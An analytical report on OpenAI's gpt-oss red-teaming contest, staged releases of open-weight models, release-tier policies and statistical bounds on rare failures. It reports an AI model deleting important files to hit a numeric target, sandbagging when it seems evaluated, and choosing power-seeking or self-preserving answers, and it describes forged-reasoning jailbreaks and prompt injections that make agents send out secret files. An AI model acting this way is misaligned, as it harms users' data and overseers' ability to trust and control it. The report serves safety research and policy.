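According to *Red-Teaming Challenge*, a participant's copy of the contest page, each team could submit up to five previously unreported flaws, with the prompts, the model's outputs and the means to reproduce them. OpenAI offered ten prizes of $50,000 and listed nine topics of interest, including deception, sabotage, leaks of private data, unsafe use of tools and behaving differently during tests.

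Entrants could inspect the weights but not change them, which ruled out fine-tuning and abliteration. The contest therefore revealed little about what a criminal could do with an altered copy. It was better suited to finding flaws that affect people who run the model as released.

Three of the seven judges, D. Sculley, Jason Wolfe and Wojciech Zaremba, worked at OpenAI. The others were Samuel Marks of Anthropic, Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and the researcher Neel Nanda. The judges scored each flaw from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, how many people it could affect, how new the flaw was, how easily others could reproduce it and how much other testers could learn from the method. They also graded the clarity of each report and the quality of any code the team supplied.

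The best estimate is that about 5,900 people signed up and just over 600 teams submitted something, though published counts differ. The participant's copy lists 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions, but these figures probably date from before the deadline. *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from the German research centre MCML, gives over 5,900 participants and a ranking of more than 600. ndurner, a blogger who spoke at the closing workshop, also counts more than 600 submissions in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. Holistic AI, a company whose team won one of the prizes, mentions both 600 submissions and 600 research teams, which are equivalent because each team made one submission.

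### What the entrants found

Gpt-oss writes out its reasoning before it answers, and often uses this reasoning to check a request against a safety policy. Several teams found that the model also followed reasoning it had not written. Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui added fake reasoning about an invented policy to a harmful request, and the model acted on that reasoning as if it were its own. Prize winners and commended teams presented fifteen entries, including this one, at the workshop in October.

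The two later developed this work into a conference paper, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). It reports that absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When the researchers kept the argument but removed the style of the model's own reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%. Hidden markers are supposed to show a model whether text comes from the user, a website or the model itself, but style seems to have more influence.

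*Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-based Safety Guardrails* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) won an honourable mention for related attacks. Some imitate the markers, whose format is public because people need it to run the model. The model then skips its safety check or follows reasoning the attacker supplied. The larger gpt-oss-120b was no more resistant.

Another commended entry reported that the model performed differently when it seemed to be under evaluation. ndurner's blog post *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* quotes the jury's praise for this "particularly interesting work in evaluation-aware sandbagging". ndurner later corrected a chart in which a wrong baseline had reversed one of the results. The entry also documented that the model did not reliably put an operator's instructions above a user's, which OpenAI had already reported in its model card.

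*Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Holistic AI's winning entry with University College London, tested the model inside a sales assistant made of six cooperating agents. The team recorded 29 separate steps in the assistant's work and, at each one, inserted prompts that had succeeded against the model alone. The success rate ranged from 13% to 87% depending on the step. Some harmful requests that had failed against the model alone also succeeded inside the assistant, so a developer that tests the model only on its own would miss them. The team ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting, which may have weakened its refusals.

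Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), from Northeastern University, found a failure that needed no attacker. In *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*, they asked the model to try to delete 90% of a set of files but to spare the important ones. It often deleted important files to reach 90%. This happened in one run out of ten when the important files came first in the list, and in every run with the other two orderings. It stopped doing this when they asked it to delete "most" of the files instead. They also got the model to carry out a destructive command in eight runs out of ten, and to publish a private key in seven out of ten, by scattering the steps among harmless requests.

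*The security paradox of local LLMs* (Migdal, 2025) drew on contest research to warn businesses that run models themselves for privacy. It reported that gpt-oss-20b could be prompted to put security holes in the code it wrote, with success rates of up to 95%.

### How reliable are the success rates?

The main jailbreak results look dramatic next to OpenAI's own tests, in which the model had resisted nearly all known jailbreaks.

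| Source | What the attack does | Success of simpler attempts | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Adds forged reasoning in the model's style | 0–4% | Over 80% |
| Chen and colleagues | Replaces the model's reasoning | Below 40% | 91–92% |
| Lin and colleagues | Sets permissive and restrictive rules against each other | 3.3% | 44.4% |
| Wicaksono and colleagues | Rewords the request up to four times | 0% | 39% |

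These percentages don't show which attack is worst, because the teams used different requests and different definitions of success. Wicaksono and colleagues counted only answers that their judge, another language model, gave the maximum harmfulness score. Chen and colleagues counted every request the model didn't refuse to get their 91–92%, and their harmfulness scores reached only 73%.

Outside the contest, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago spent about 15 hours on gpt-oss-20b and published their results before the contest closed. They found the model "exceptionally robust" to ordinary jailbreaks, but an attack that repeated imitation reasoning many times succeeded on about 85% of requests when they could retry with different wordings. They withheld the code and the exact prompts.

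Lin and colleagues asked for the code, got no reply before the deadline, and rebuilt the attack from the public description. Their version worked on one of 30 requests in one experiment and 28.4% of the time in another. This doesn't mean the original result was wrong, because the tests differed. Lin and colleagues used far fewer repetitions and took their requests directly from standard tests, while the Chicago team reworded theirs to be less direct and counted any answer with non-trivial harmful information as a success. But the published success rates for roughly the same attack are about 3%, 28% and 85%, which is a good reason not to rely on any one of them.

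The general finding is better supported than the figures. Ye and Cui, Chen and colleagues, and the Chicago team all got gpt-oss to accept forged reasoning, using different methods and different requests. Lin and colleagues also confirmed that the model resists plain harmful requests. None of the 30 they tried drew a harmful answer in ordinary use, and a systematic search through the model's likely answers found a harmful one for only two.

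### Where the findings went

The winners were due to be announced on September 15, almost six weeks after release. If gpt-oss-20b had been a hosted model, OpenAI could have blocked some of the attacks within days of the first reports. Roe and colleagues thought that defending against theirs would be "largely trivial" for a provider, which could strip out the imitation markers and flag extreme repetition. Businesses that run their own copies can do the same, but each has to hear about the attack first. Cisco's *How Safe Are GPT-OSS-Safeguard Models* advises operators to monitor conversations, filter content and limit the rate of requests. The forgery that Ye and Cui devised will be harder to filter out, because it can consist of ordinary sentences.

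Publishing the entries also helped attackers, especially those who want to hijack a company's agent and need a working input. Ye and colleagues tested this kind of attack by hiding a command in a web page that an agent had to summarise. With an ordinary planted command, gpt-oss-20b sent a secret file to the attacker in 26% of attempts. When they added forged reasoning, every model they tested sent the file in at least 56% of attempts. The contest rules kept entries private only until the deadline, but a longer delay would not have helped much, because no fix was coming for the copies already in use.

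The findings had more effect on research. Chen and colleagues' paper appeared at NeurIPS and Ye and colleagues' at ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Wicaksono and colleagues published the recorded steps of their sales assistant as a dataset so others could repeat the tests. Some results also applied to other developers' models. One attack by Chen and colleagues succeeded 65% to 89% of the time on three open models from the Qwen, Phi and DeepSeek families.

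It is harder to tell what OpenAI did with the findings. At the launch, it promised that "every new issue found can become a reusable test" and that new attacks would inspire stronger defences. OpenAI's GPT-5 models resist forged reasoning better than gpt-oss, with attack success rates of 17% to 52%, but OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after the contest opened, so the contest is unlikely to be the reason. The newsletter LobsterBlog reports that Cui could still get dangerous answers from GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. Ye and colleagues think that developers mostly train models to recognise known attacks, without fixing the models' underlying confusion about who wrote the text.

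*GPT-Red* (2026) is the clearest sign of related work at OpenAI. It describes an AI attacker that the company trained against its own models. This attacker also forges reasoning, and it succeeds up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against later ones. OpenAI may have taken the idea of forging reasoning from the contest, but the attacker could also have found it by trial and error. The paper shows that contest results can become reusable tests, because OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on data from a different public contest, held in 2025.

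OpenAI has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a set of filter models built on gpt-oss, on Hugging Face. ROOST's *Open Collaboration in Action* describes a later event where 75 participants experimented with these filters and some tried to defeat them. Operators can use the filters to protect the copies of gpt-oss they already run, whether or not the contest influenced the filters.

### A bounty on a hosted model

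In the same weeks, OpenAI was preparing a private search for flaws in GPT-5. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. OpenAI chose the participants from applicants and a list of trusted specialists, and a nondisclosure agreement covered everything they found.

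This bounty also began after release, with testing from September 16. But OpenAI ran the model, so it could block a successful prompt for every user before others learned of it. Secrecy gave the company time to do this, but it also kept outsiders from checking how many jailbreaks the participants found or whether OpenAI fixed them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the same arrangement, with five questions instead of ten.

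Anyone, including developers of other models, could learn from the entries to the public contest, but OpenAI could not use them to protect people who had already downloaded gpt-oss-20b.

### Useful research or publicity?

Two days after the launch, Weedon (2025), a former head of red-teaming at the games company Niantic, published *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*. Weedon commended OpenAI for seeking outside help, but objected that a search for new flaws overlooks known harms, such as sexual images of children, misinformation and unhealthy attachment to chatbots. OpenAI had not made clear which flaws it already knew of, whether it had dealt with them, or how it would act on new ones. Without that information, Weedon argued, outsiders can't tell real safety work from "accountability theater".

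*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) had already questioned whether the practice is a "silver bullet or security theater". It reviewed six earlier exercises and found that companies do not disclose all their methods. The Kaggle contest did rather well on disclosure, since its topics, rules and scoring were public. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* found that, across 22,500 automated attacks, success rates were higher with instructions that included examples of harm and lower with instructions that defined the harm. Readers therefore need to see the instructions to interpret the results.

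The organisers argued that thousands of independent people would notice subtle problems that a company's staff had missed, and that reproducible reports would help everyone who builds or tests models. The results support this to a fair extent. A standard safety test would probably not have revealed the model's tendency to delete exactly 90% of the files, for example. OpenAI had also said the contest was meant to shape future safety tools and tests, not to repair gpt-oss-20b, and it did produce material for those tools and tests.

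Weedon's criticism of the scope is still fair. An exact duplicate of a known flaw scored zero for novelty, so teams had little reason to measure how often a familiar problem occurred or whether it was worse in some languages. Although the contest was a good way to find new kinds of failure, its results are therefore a poor guide to how safe the model is overall.

### What a contest before release would need

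OpenAI had already taken part in a contest that included unreleased models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how members of the public attacked 22 models, several of them unreleased, between March 8 and April 6, 2025. Entrants used a hosted service that hid the models' names, and the models acted as agents with simulated tools in 44 invented scenarios. Gray Swan, which ran the contest, reports that OpenAI and other developers helped fund the $171,800 in prizes and that the UK AI Security Institute reviewed disputed results by hand.

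An open-weight developer could do the same during a hosted trial, before publishing the weights. It would have to keep the model's identity secret, as Gray Swan does in its *Dangerous Reasoning Challenge*, where entrants who try to identify a model risk disqualification. It would also need to score entries quickly. The human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used software to check whether an agent had completed both the user's task and the attacker's, which is much faster than having seven experts read 600 reports. But automatic scoring works best when the organisers can define success in advance, and it would probably have missed some of the stranger findings about gpt-oss-20b.

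Rules that suit a hosted contest can also exclude useful methods. Gray Swan's challenge forbids automated tools for fairness. Entrants could use them at an earlier contest on OLMo, an open-weight model protected by a separate filter, and CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* calls them "a huge boost". Ye and Cui examined the model's activations, and Chen and colleagues used its gradients to find better attacks. Entrants in an ordinary hosted contest could have done neither, so the developer would have to let some of them run such tests remotely.

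The greatest drawback is delay. On the gpt-oss schedule, the developer would wait through three weeks of attacks and about two weeks of judging for a full list of winners, then have to retrain the model and test it again. Staff could start on repairs as reports arrived, but the release might still slip by two months. Entrants would also have to keep their findings private until the release.

A delay of that length might well have given OpenAI enough time to train away the fixation on numerical targets, which disappeared with a small change of wording. The model would probably still have been vulnerable to forged reasoning, since OpenAI's hosted models remained vulnerable long afterwards. But OpenAI would have known about this weakness when it decided whether to publish the weights, and could have warned businesses on release day not to let the model read untrusted web pages while it had access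 to their secrets.

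## Can a model be tried as a hosted service before its weights are released?

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can first offer the model as a service run on its own machines. During this period, it can patch the model for every user at once and still decide to keep the weights private. This is the main idea behind staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps, taking each one only if the evidence so far supports it. Thinking Machines, which favours the approach, points out that the steps need not end in open weights.

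### What a hosted stage can and cannot find

A developer might start with a few vetted testers, then open the service to paying customers, then to everyone. Its staff read complaints and search the logs for jailbreaks, hijacked agents, needless refusals and mistakes. They turn these into training examples, retrain the model, serve the new weights and watch for new problems. Once serious problems are rare, they publish the weights they have been serving.

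A hosted model has far more customers than testers, and customers use it in ways that testers wouldn't think of. A red team that holds 2,000 conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 100,000, but a service with a million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily, though someone would still have to notice them. Other problems come to light quickly. Within three days of Claude Fable 5's launch as a hosted model, researchers had found the bypass described earlier and the US government had heard about it.

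During a hosted trial, the quickest way to fix a flaw is usually to adjust the classifier that screens requests. But the classifier stays on the developer's servers, so a flaw that only the classifier blocks will be exposed again once the weights are released. The classifier can also hide flaws during the trial, because nobody learns how the model would have answered a blocked request. To get the full benefit of the trial, the developer has to test the blocked requests on the model alone and train the fixes into the weights.

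A hosted trial reveals very little about tampering, because outsiders can't alter weights they don't have. A hosted fine-tuning service comes closest to allowing this, but the provider can watch what customers do and cut them off, so the developer still has to arrange proper tampering tests separately. The trial may also miss the most patient attackers, who have a reason to keep a new jailbreak secret until the weights are public. If they use it during the trial, the developer may spot it and train the model to resist it, but after the release they can keep using it against those weights indefinitely.

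### GLM-5.3: two weeks between launch and weights

Z.AI tried a short staged release in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a further-trained version of GLM-5.2. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reported at the launch that Z.AI had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities, but its skill at exploiting them seems to have been the larger surprise. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

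When Z.AI announced the model on August 14, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that a small group of launch partners would get access first and that Z.AI would then widen it. Only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Paying customers also had access before the weights came out, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists subscription and API prices at a time when the weights were still to come. Z.AI announced that the weights were ready to download on the evening of August 28, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). (A post by an Italian company, noze's *GLM-5.3*, dates the files to August 25, so they may have appeared before the announcement.)

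Outsiders can't tell whether the weights Z.AI released on August 28 differed from the ones it was serving on August 14, so it is unclear whether the company fixed anything in between. The model card has detailed notes on coding and hacking tests but no safety results or list of changes, and Z.AI does not appear to have published these elsewhere. The company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and attackers can remove the model's refusals. The two weeks between these stages are also only half the time that the European Union's code of practice suggests for most evaluations.

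The restriction on sensitive functions could not last either. Z.AI acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. The one condition it kept in the licence requires a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to pass a Z.AI security review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a hosted service. This may improve safety at a few very large hosts with many users, but it does not stop a criminal from running a private copy.

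The delay may have done more good by giving people time to fix other software than by improving the model itself. Z.AI said on August 14 that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws in other people's software, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for more. Fixing these flaws protects the public even if an attacker removes the model's refusals, because fewer flaws are left to exploit. But two weeks is a short time for volunteers to write fixes and users to install them.

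TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) reports that Z.AI first tested the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash anonymously, under the name Ox Alpha. An anonymous trial shows a developer how people use a model when they aren't influenced by its maker's reputation, but users who find a flaw don't know which company to tell. Flash has a standard licence without the security review. By September 2, according to noze, it had 441,348 downloads, nearly five times as many as the larger model.

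### The gpt-oss delay

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss without first offering it to the public as a hosted service. On July 11, 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was delaying the release planned for the following week to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He said OpenAI did not yet know how long this would take. The company released the weights on August 5, about three weeks later than planned.

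OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the extra tests led to any change in the model. Extra testing time is useful for worst-case fine-tuning, which customers of a hosted service could not have done for the company, but it provides no evidence from real use. In a three-week hosted trial, customers might have discovered the smaller model's tendency to delete important files to reach a numerical target, which contest entrants found only after the release.

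### Turning test results into a decision

Even with more time and more testing, a developer still needs a rule for what result should stop a release. Two Chinese documents from late 2026 propose such rules. One is a policy that the developer DeepSeek summarised on its website on December 3, and the other is the framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November.

DeepSeek assesses the hosted service and the weights separately. For each, the company asks what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that form of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). Before publishing a model's weights, it tests the model with the safeguards on its servers switched off. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer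 reliably steer, modify or shut down the model.

Asking what a model is inclined to do is more useful for some of these risks than for others. A business that runs the model unaltered benefits if the model is not inclined to deceive people, even if it is able to. But this offers little protection against a criminal, who can train the model to behave differently.

For each risk, DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading hosted models. A model may be in a low tier for biology and a high one for cyberattacks. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek does not use overall benchmark rankings to assign these tiers.

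Concordia AI and Z.AI sort models into three zones by the risk that remains after safeguards, including the risk from altered copies. Their red lines are outcomes a developer must never accept, and their yellow lines are early warnings that call for stronger measures.

| Rule | Level | When it applies | What the developer may do with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | L1 | The model is weaker than the best open-weight model in that risk area | Publish after the applicable safety tests |
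| DeepSeek | L2 | It matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the leading hosted ones | Publish after further analysis, mitigation and approval by an internal committee |
| DeepSeek | L3 | It matches or beats the leading hosted models | Publish only with the committee's approval and a documented safety margin below the red line |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI | Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from altered copies | Publish with documentation and watch for reports of harm |
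| Concordia AI and Z.AI | Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further safeguards | Widen access in stages, or limit it to vetted users |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI | Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release |

The tier a model gets under DeepSeek's system could depend heavily on the choice of test, as GLM-5.3's results show. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. This result alone would put GLM-5.3 in L3. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, higher than the other open-weight models Z.AI listed but well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. That result would put it in L2. A developer using these tiers has to decide which abilities matter most before it sees the scores.

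The tiers also shift as new open-weight models come out. Before GLM-5.3 was released, a model that scored 50% on ExploitBench would have been in L2. Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, the same model would have dropped to L1, though it was no less dangerous. This is the weakness of marginal risk discussed earlier. DeepSeek's red lines may limit the problem, but the extra analysis of how close a model comes to them starts only at L2.

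The zones depend less directly on what rivals have released. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four things together: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after the most capable attackers have retrained it, and how well society could withstand the harm. This covers more of what matters, but there is no formula for combining the four, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. Tse and colleagues also ask developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change, including a change in how they release the model, so passing the tests as a hosted service is not enough to justify publishing the weights. If a developer discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework offers only measures for others to take.

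### Should open models face a lower limit?

Tse and colleagues argue that an ability which is acceptable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in an open one. Let *h* be the harm that people would do with a model if nothing stopped them, *s* the share of it that the provider's safeguards prevent, and *L* the most harm that the developer will accept. The conditions for release are then:

*hosted: h × (1 − s) ≤ L*

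*open: h ≤ L*

The second condition leaves out *s* because attackers can remove the safeguards from an open model. If a provider's safeguards prevented, say, 90% of the harm, a hosted model could be ten times as dangerous as an open one and still meet the same limit. The case for a lower threshold is weaker if the provider's safeguards often fail.

These conditions also leave out the harm that a model prevents when defenders use its open weights, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. Tse and colleagues accept that openness can make society more resilient in this way, and that developers may be able to raise the thresholds over time. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could be acceptable next year if defenders improve their protections in the meantime.

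Until the weights are released, researchers can't study the model's internal states, and defenders whose data must stay in-house can't use the model at all. Z.AI argues that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed providers should not control them. Businesses also lose a cheaper alternative. On an index of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.3 scored 60 points at $0.68 per task, and Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34.

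These drawbacks were small for GLM-5.3, since the delay was short and many people could use the hosted version. They would be much larger if developers kept their best models private for years. Thinking Machines adds that the stages have to move quickly, or what defenders learn from one model will be out of date. As a compromise, the yellow zone lets approved researchers download the weights, but a limited release can quickly become public, as LLaMA's did when it leaked.

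Experts disagree about how urgent the danger is. Three days after Z.AI's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells competing hosted models, and its own agents had recently broken into Hugging Face. The article in The Batch suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model, never achieved the most severe kind of attack in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best hosted models, with their safeguards off, achieved it in an average of 20. But Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.AI's comparison, far below GLM-5.3, so its failure is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 is harmless.

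### Who applies the rules?

Both sets of rules are voluntary, and the developer judges its own results. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026), the committee that approves weights in L2 and L3 has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The company may invite outside experts when it sees a need. The written record that justifies an L3 release is internal, so outsiders would have to trust that the safety margin was large enough.

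The November framework has a similar problem. It calls for outside audits with full access to the weights, but no developer has to arrange one. Z.AI helped write the framework and cites the staged release of its own GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. In August, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as Wagner knew, no Chinese lab had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of open weights. That may well be true, and it would be a change, but Concordia AI is Z.AI's partner in the framework, so it is not a neutral judge of Z.AI's conduct.

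Publishing a rule at least lets outsiders hold a company to it. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek's L3 rule will be the hardest to keep because it applies to models that match the world's best, which the company will most want to release.

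## How much does a clean test result prove?

The most reassuring test result before an open release is that skilled testers tried hard and found nothing serious. Even that result can't rule out rare failures, because the testing was limited, and people can go on attacking the same weights for years after release.

Statistics can help most with flaws that an attacker has to search for, such as a new jailbreak or a hidden instruction that hijacks a company's agent. They help less with tampering, which usually succeeds no matter how many jailbreaks failed before release.

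### The rule of three

Suppose that every test has the same unknown chance *p* of exposing a failure, and that the tests are independent. The chance that *n* tests in a row expose nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

*n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3*

*p ≈ 3/n*

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when *p* is small. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean result would have less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

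The same rule works for hours of attack. If testers spend 4,000 hours on a model, about what two people work in a year, and find no serious bypass, the upper bound is 3/4,000, or 0.00075 bypasses per hour. If 10,000 people each spend 100 hours attacking the released model, a million hours in total, the bound allows up to 750 finds. The true number could be much lower, or zero, but the testing has not shown this. To bring the bound down to one find in a million hours, the developer would need three million hours of testing without a serious bypass, or about 1,500 people working for a year.

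The provider of a hosted model could fix the flaw after the first find and might prevent most of the other 749, but the developer of an open-weight model could not.

The rule's assumptions also don't hold in practice. Attackers learn from failed attempts, so they are more likely to succeed in their hundredth hour than in their first. Testers share ideas, and fifty people who try the same public jailbreak provide little more evidence than one. Attackers on an open-weight model can use its gradients, which testers of a hosted version may not have had. Someone may also invent a new kind of attack. Most of these problems make a clean result look better than it is, though a developer can partly offset them by hiring testers who are more skilled than the average attacker.

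The bound also depends on the mix of tests. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo work out how to adjust such bounds when the mix of demands in use differs from the mix in testing. If only 400 of the 4,000 hours went into attacking the model as an agent, the bound for agents is 3/400, which is ten times weaker. This is the relevant bound for a company that uses the model only as an agent.

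### Why the attacker needs only one flaw

Fixing the flaws that testers find may help less than one would expect from the number fixed. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the security engineer Ross Anderson (2001) imagined a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker, Paddy, can do 1,000 hours of testing a year, while the defender, Brian, can do 10 million.

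In a year, Paddy can expect to find one bug and Brian about 10,000. But the chance that Brian has found any particular bug, including Paddy's, is 10 million divided by a billion, or 1%. (The 2001 paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't fit its assumptions. *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter in the 2008 edition of Anderson's textbook, has the correct figures.) Even if Brian had 100 million hours a year, he would need a decade to reach a 63% chance of finding Paddy's bug, and Paddy would have found about nine more by then.

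Anderson also described ways around this problem. If many bugs share a cause, one repair can remove them all, as when a new compiler blocks a whole class of memory errors. Designers can also make the critical part of a system small enough to check completely. The first method gives some hope for language models. A developer who could teach a model to recognise who wrote each piece of text might stop thousands of prompt injections at once. The second is harder to apply, because a model's safety behaviour isn't confined to a small, separate part that anyone could check.

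By the 2020 edition, Anderson thought that a product's security depended less on testing before sale than on how long and how diligently its maker would patch it. In *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), he recalls that makers of cars and medical devices once "tested them to death" before sale and then hoped for the best, because patching required a physical recall. They have since started putting their products online so they can patch them. An open-weight developer still has to rely on testing before release, because it can neither patch nor recall the model afterwards.

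### A worst-case bound

The rule of three applies only when testers find nothing. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives a bound for software whose makers fix faults as they find them.

Take a fault that causes failures at a rate of λ per hour. The chance that it survives *T* hours of testing is e^(−λT). It can cause trouble later only if it survives, so the failure rate to expect from it after testing is:

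*λ × e^(−λT)*

A fault with a high λ will probably show itself and get fixed. One with a very low λ will probably survive but seldom cause a failure. The worst case is in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives λ = 1/T, and putting that back into the expression gives 1/(eT), where *e* is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this on average, so if the software had *N* faults when testing began:

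*expected failure rate after testing ≤ N/(eT)*

With 100 faults at the start and 4,000 hours of testing and repair, the bound is about 0.009 failures per hour, or one failure every 109 hours. Doubling the testing time halves the bound.

This result assumes that testers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure, that the fix does not affect other faults, and that the faults do not overlap. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 2002) relaxes the first assumption. If a fault causes *d* failures before testers succeed in fixing it, the bound becomes Nd/(eT). Retraining a language model often makes an attack work less often without stopping it, so *d* could be well above one.

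The more basic difficulty is deciding what *N* means for a neural network, which has no faulty lines of code to count. A role-play jailbreak that works in thirty wordings and four languages could count as one fault or as 120. The wordings work at different rates, and others in between may also work. Retraining against one attack can also make the model weaker or stronger against others, but the bound assumes that their rates stay the same. A developer could count families of attack instead, but the count would depend on where it drew the boundaries between families, and the bound would change in direct proportion.

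Another formula avoids counting faults. Bishop and Bloomfield compare their result with one by Littlewood and Strigini, who begin by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After *T* hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is:

*T/(T + t)*

After 4,000 clean hours, a model would have a 50% chance of surviving the next 4,000 and a 0.4% chance of surviving a million. This pessimistic result follows partly from the starting assumption that the flaw exists. If there is a 90% chance that a system has no fault, its chance of surviving never falls below 90%, however long people attack it. A good reason to believe that a flaw is absent can therefore increase confidence more than a great deal of extra testing. Filtering the pretraining data might provide such a reason for jailbreaks that depend on the knowledge it removes.

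### Forecasting failures from near misses

A test that records only success or failure doesn't show how likely each outcome was. Two prompts may both draw a refusal even though one had a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer and the other had a one-in-a-billion chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure these chances and use them to predict failures that have not happened yet.

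They call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. The danger in a large deployment comes mainly from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, and the highest value in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, describes how quickly it should rise. Jones and colleagues first convert each probability *p* into a score:

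*score = −ln(−ln p)*

They assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of the three standard distributions for extreme values. The highest score among *n* prompts should then rise linearly with ln *n*. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-100-million chance of getting a harmful answer (10⁻⁸), and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, it will be 4.5 at 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 at 100,000. The worst of the 100,000 would then get a harmful answer about once in 2,400 tries, although the original test would almost certainly have recorded no failures.

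Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. They compared forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts with the results from larger sets. In a second experiment, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different standing instructions and predicted how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest.

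| What they predicted | Average error, extreme-value method | Average error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a specific harmful answer from the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Chance of a misaligned choice under the worst instructions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
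| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten and an error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50. For the worst prompt, 72% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth, so some of the others must have been very far off. The method underestimated the true figure 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model that it should have held back.

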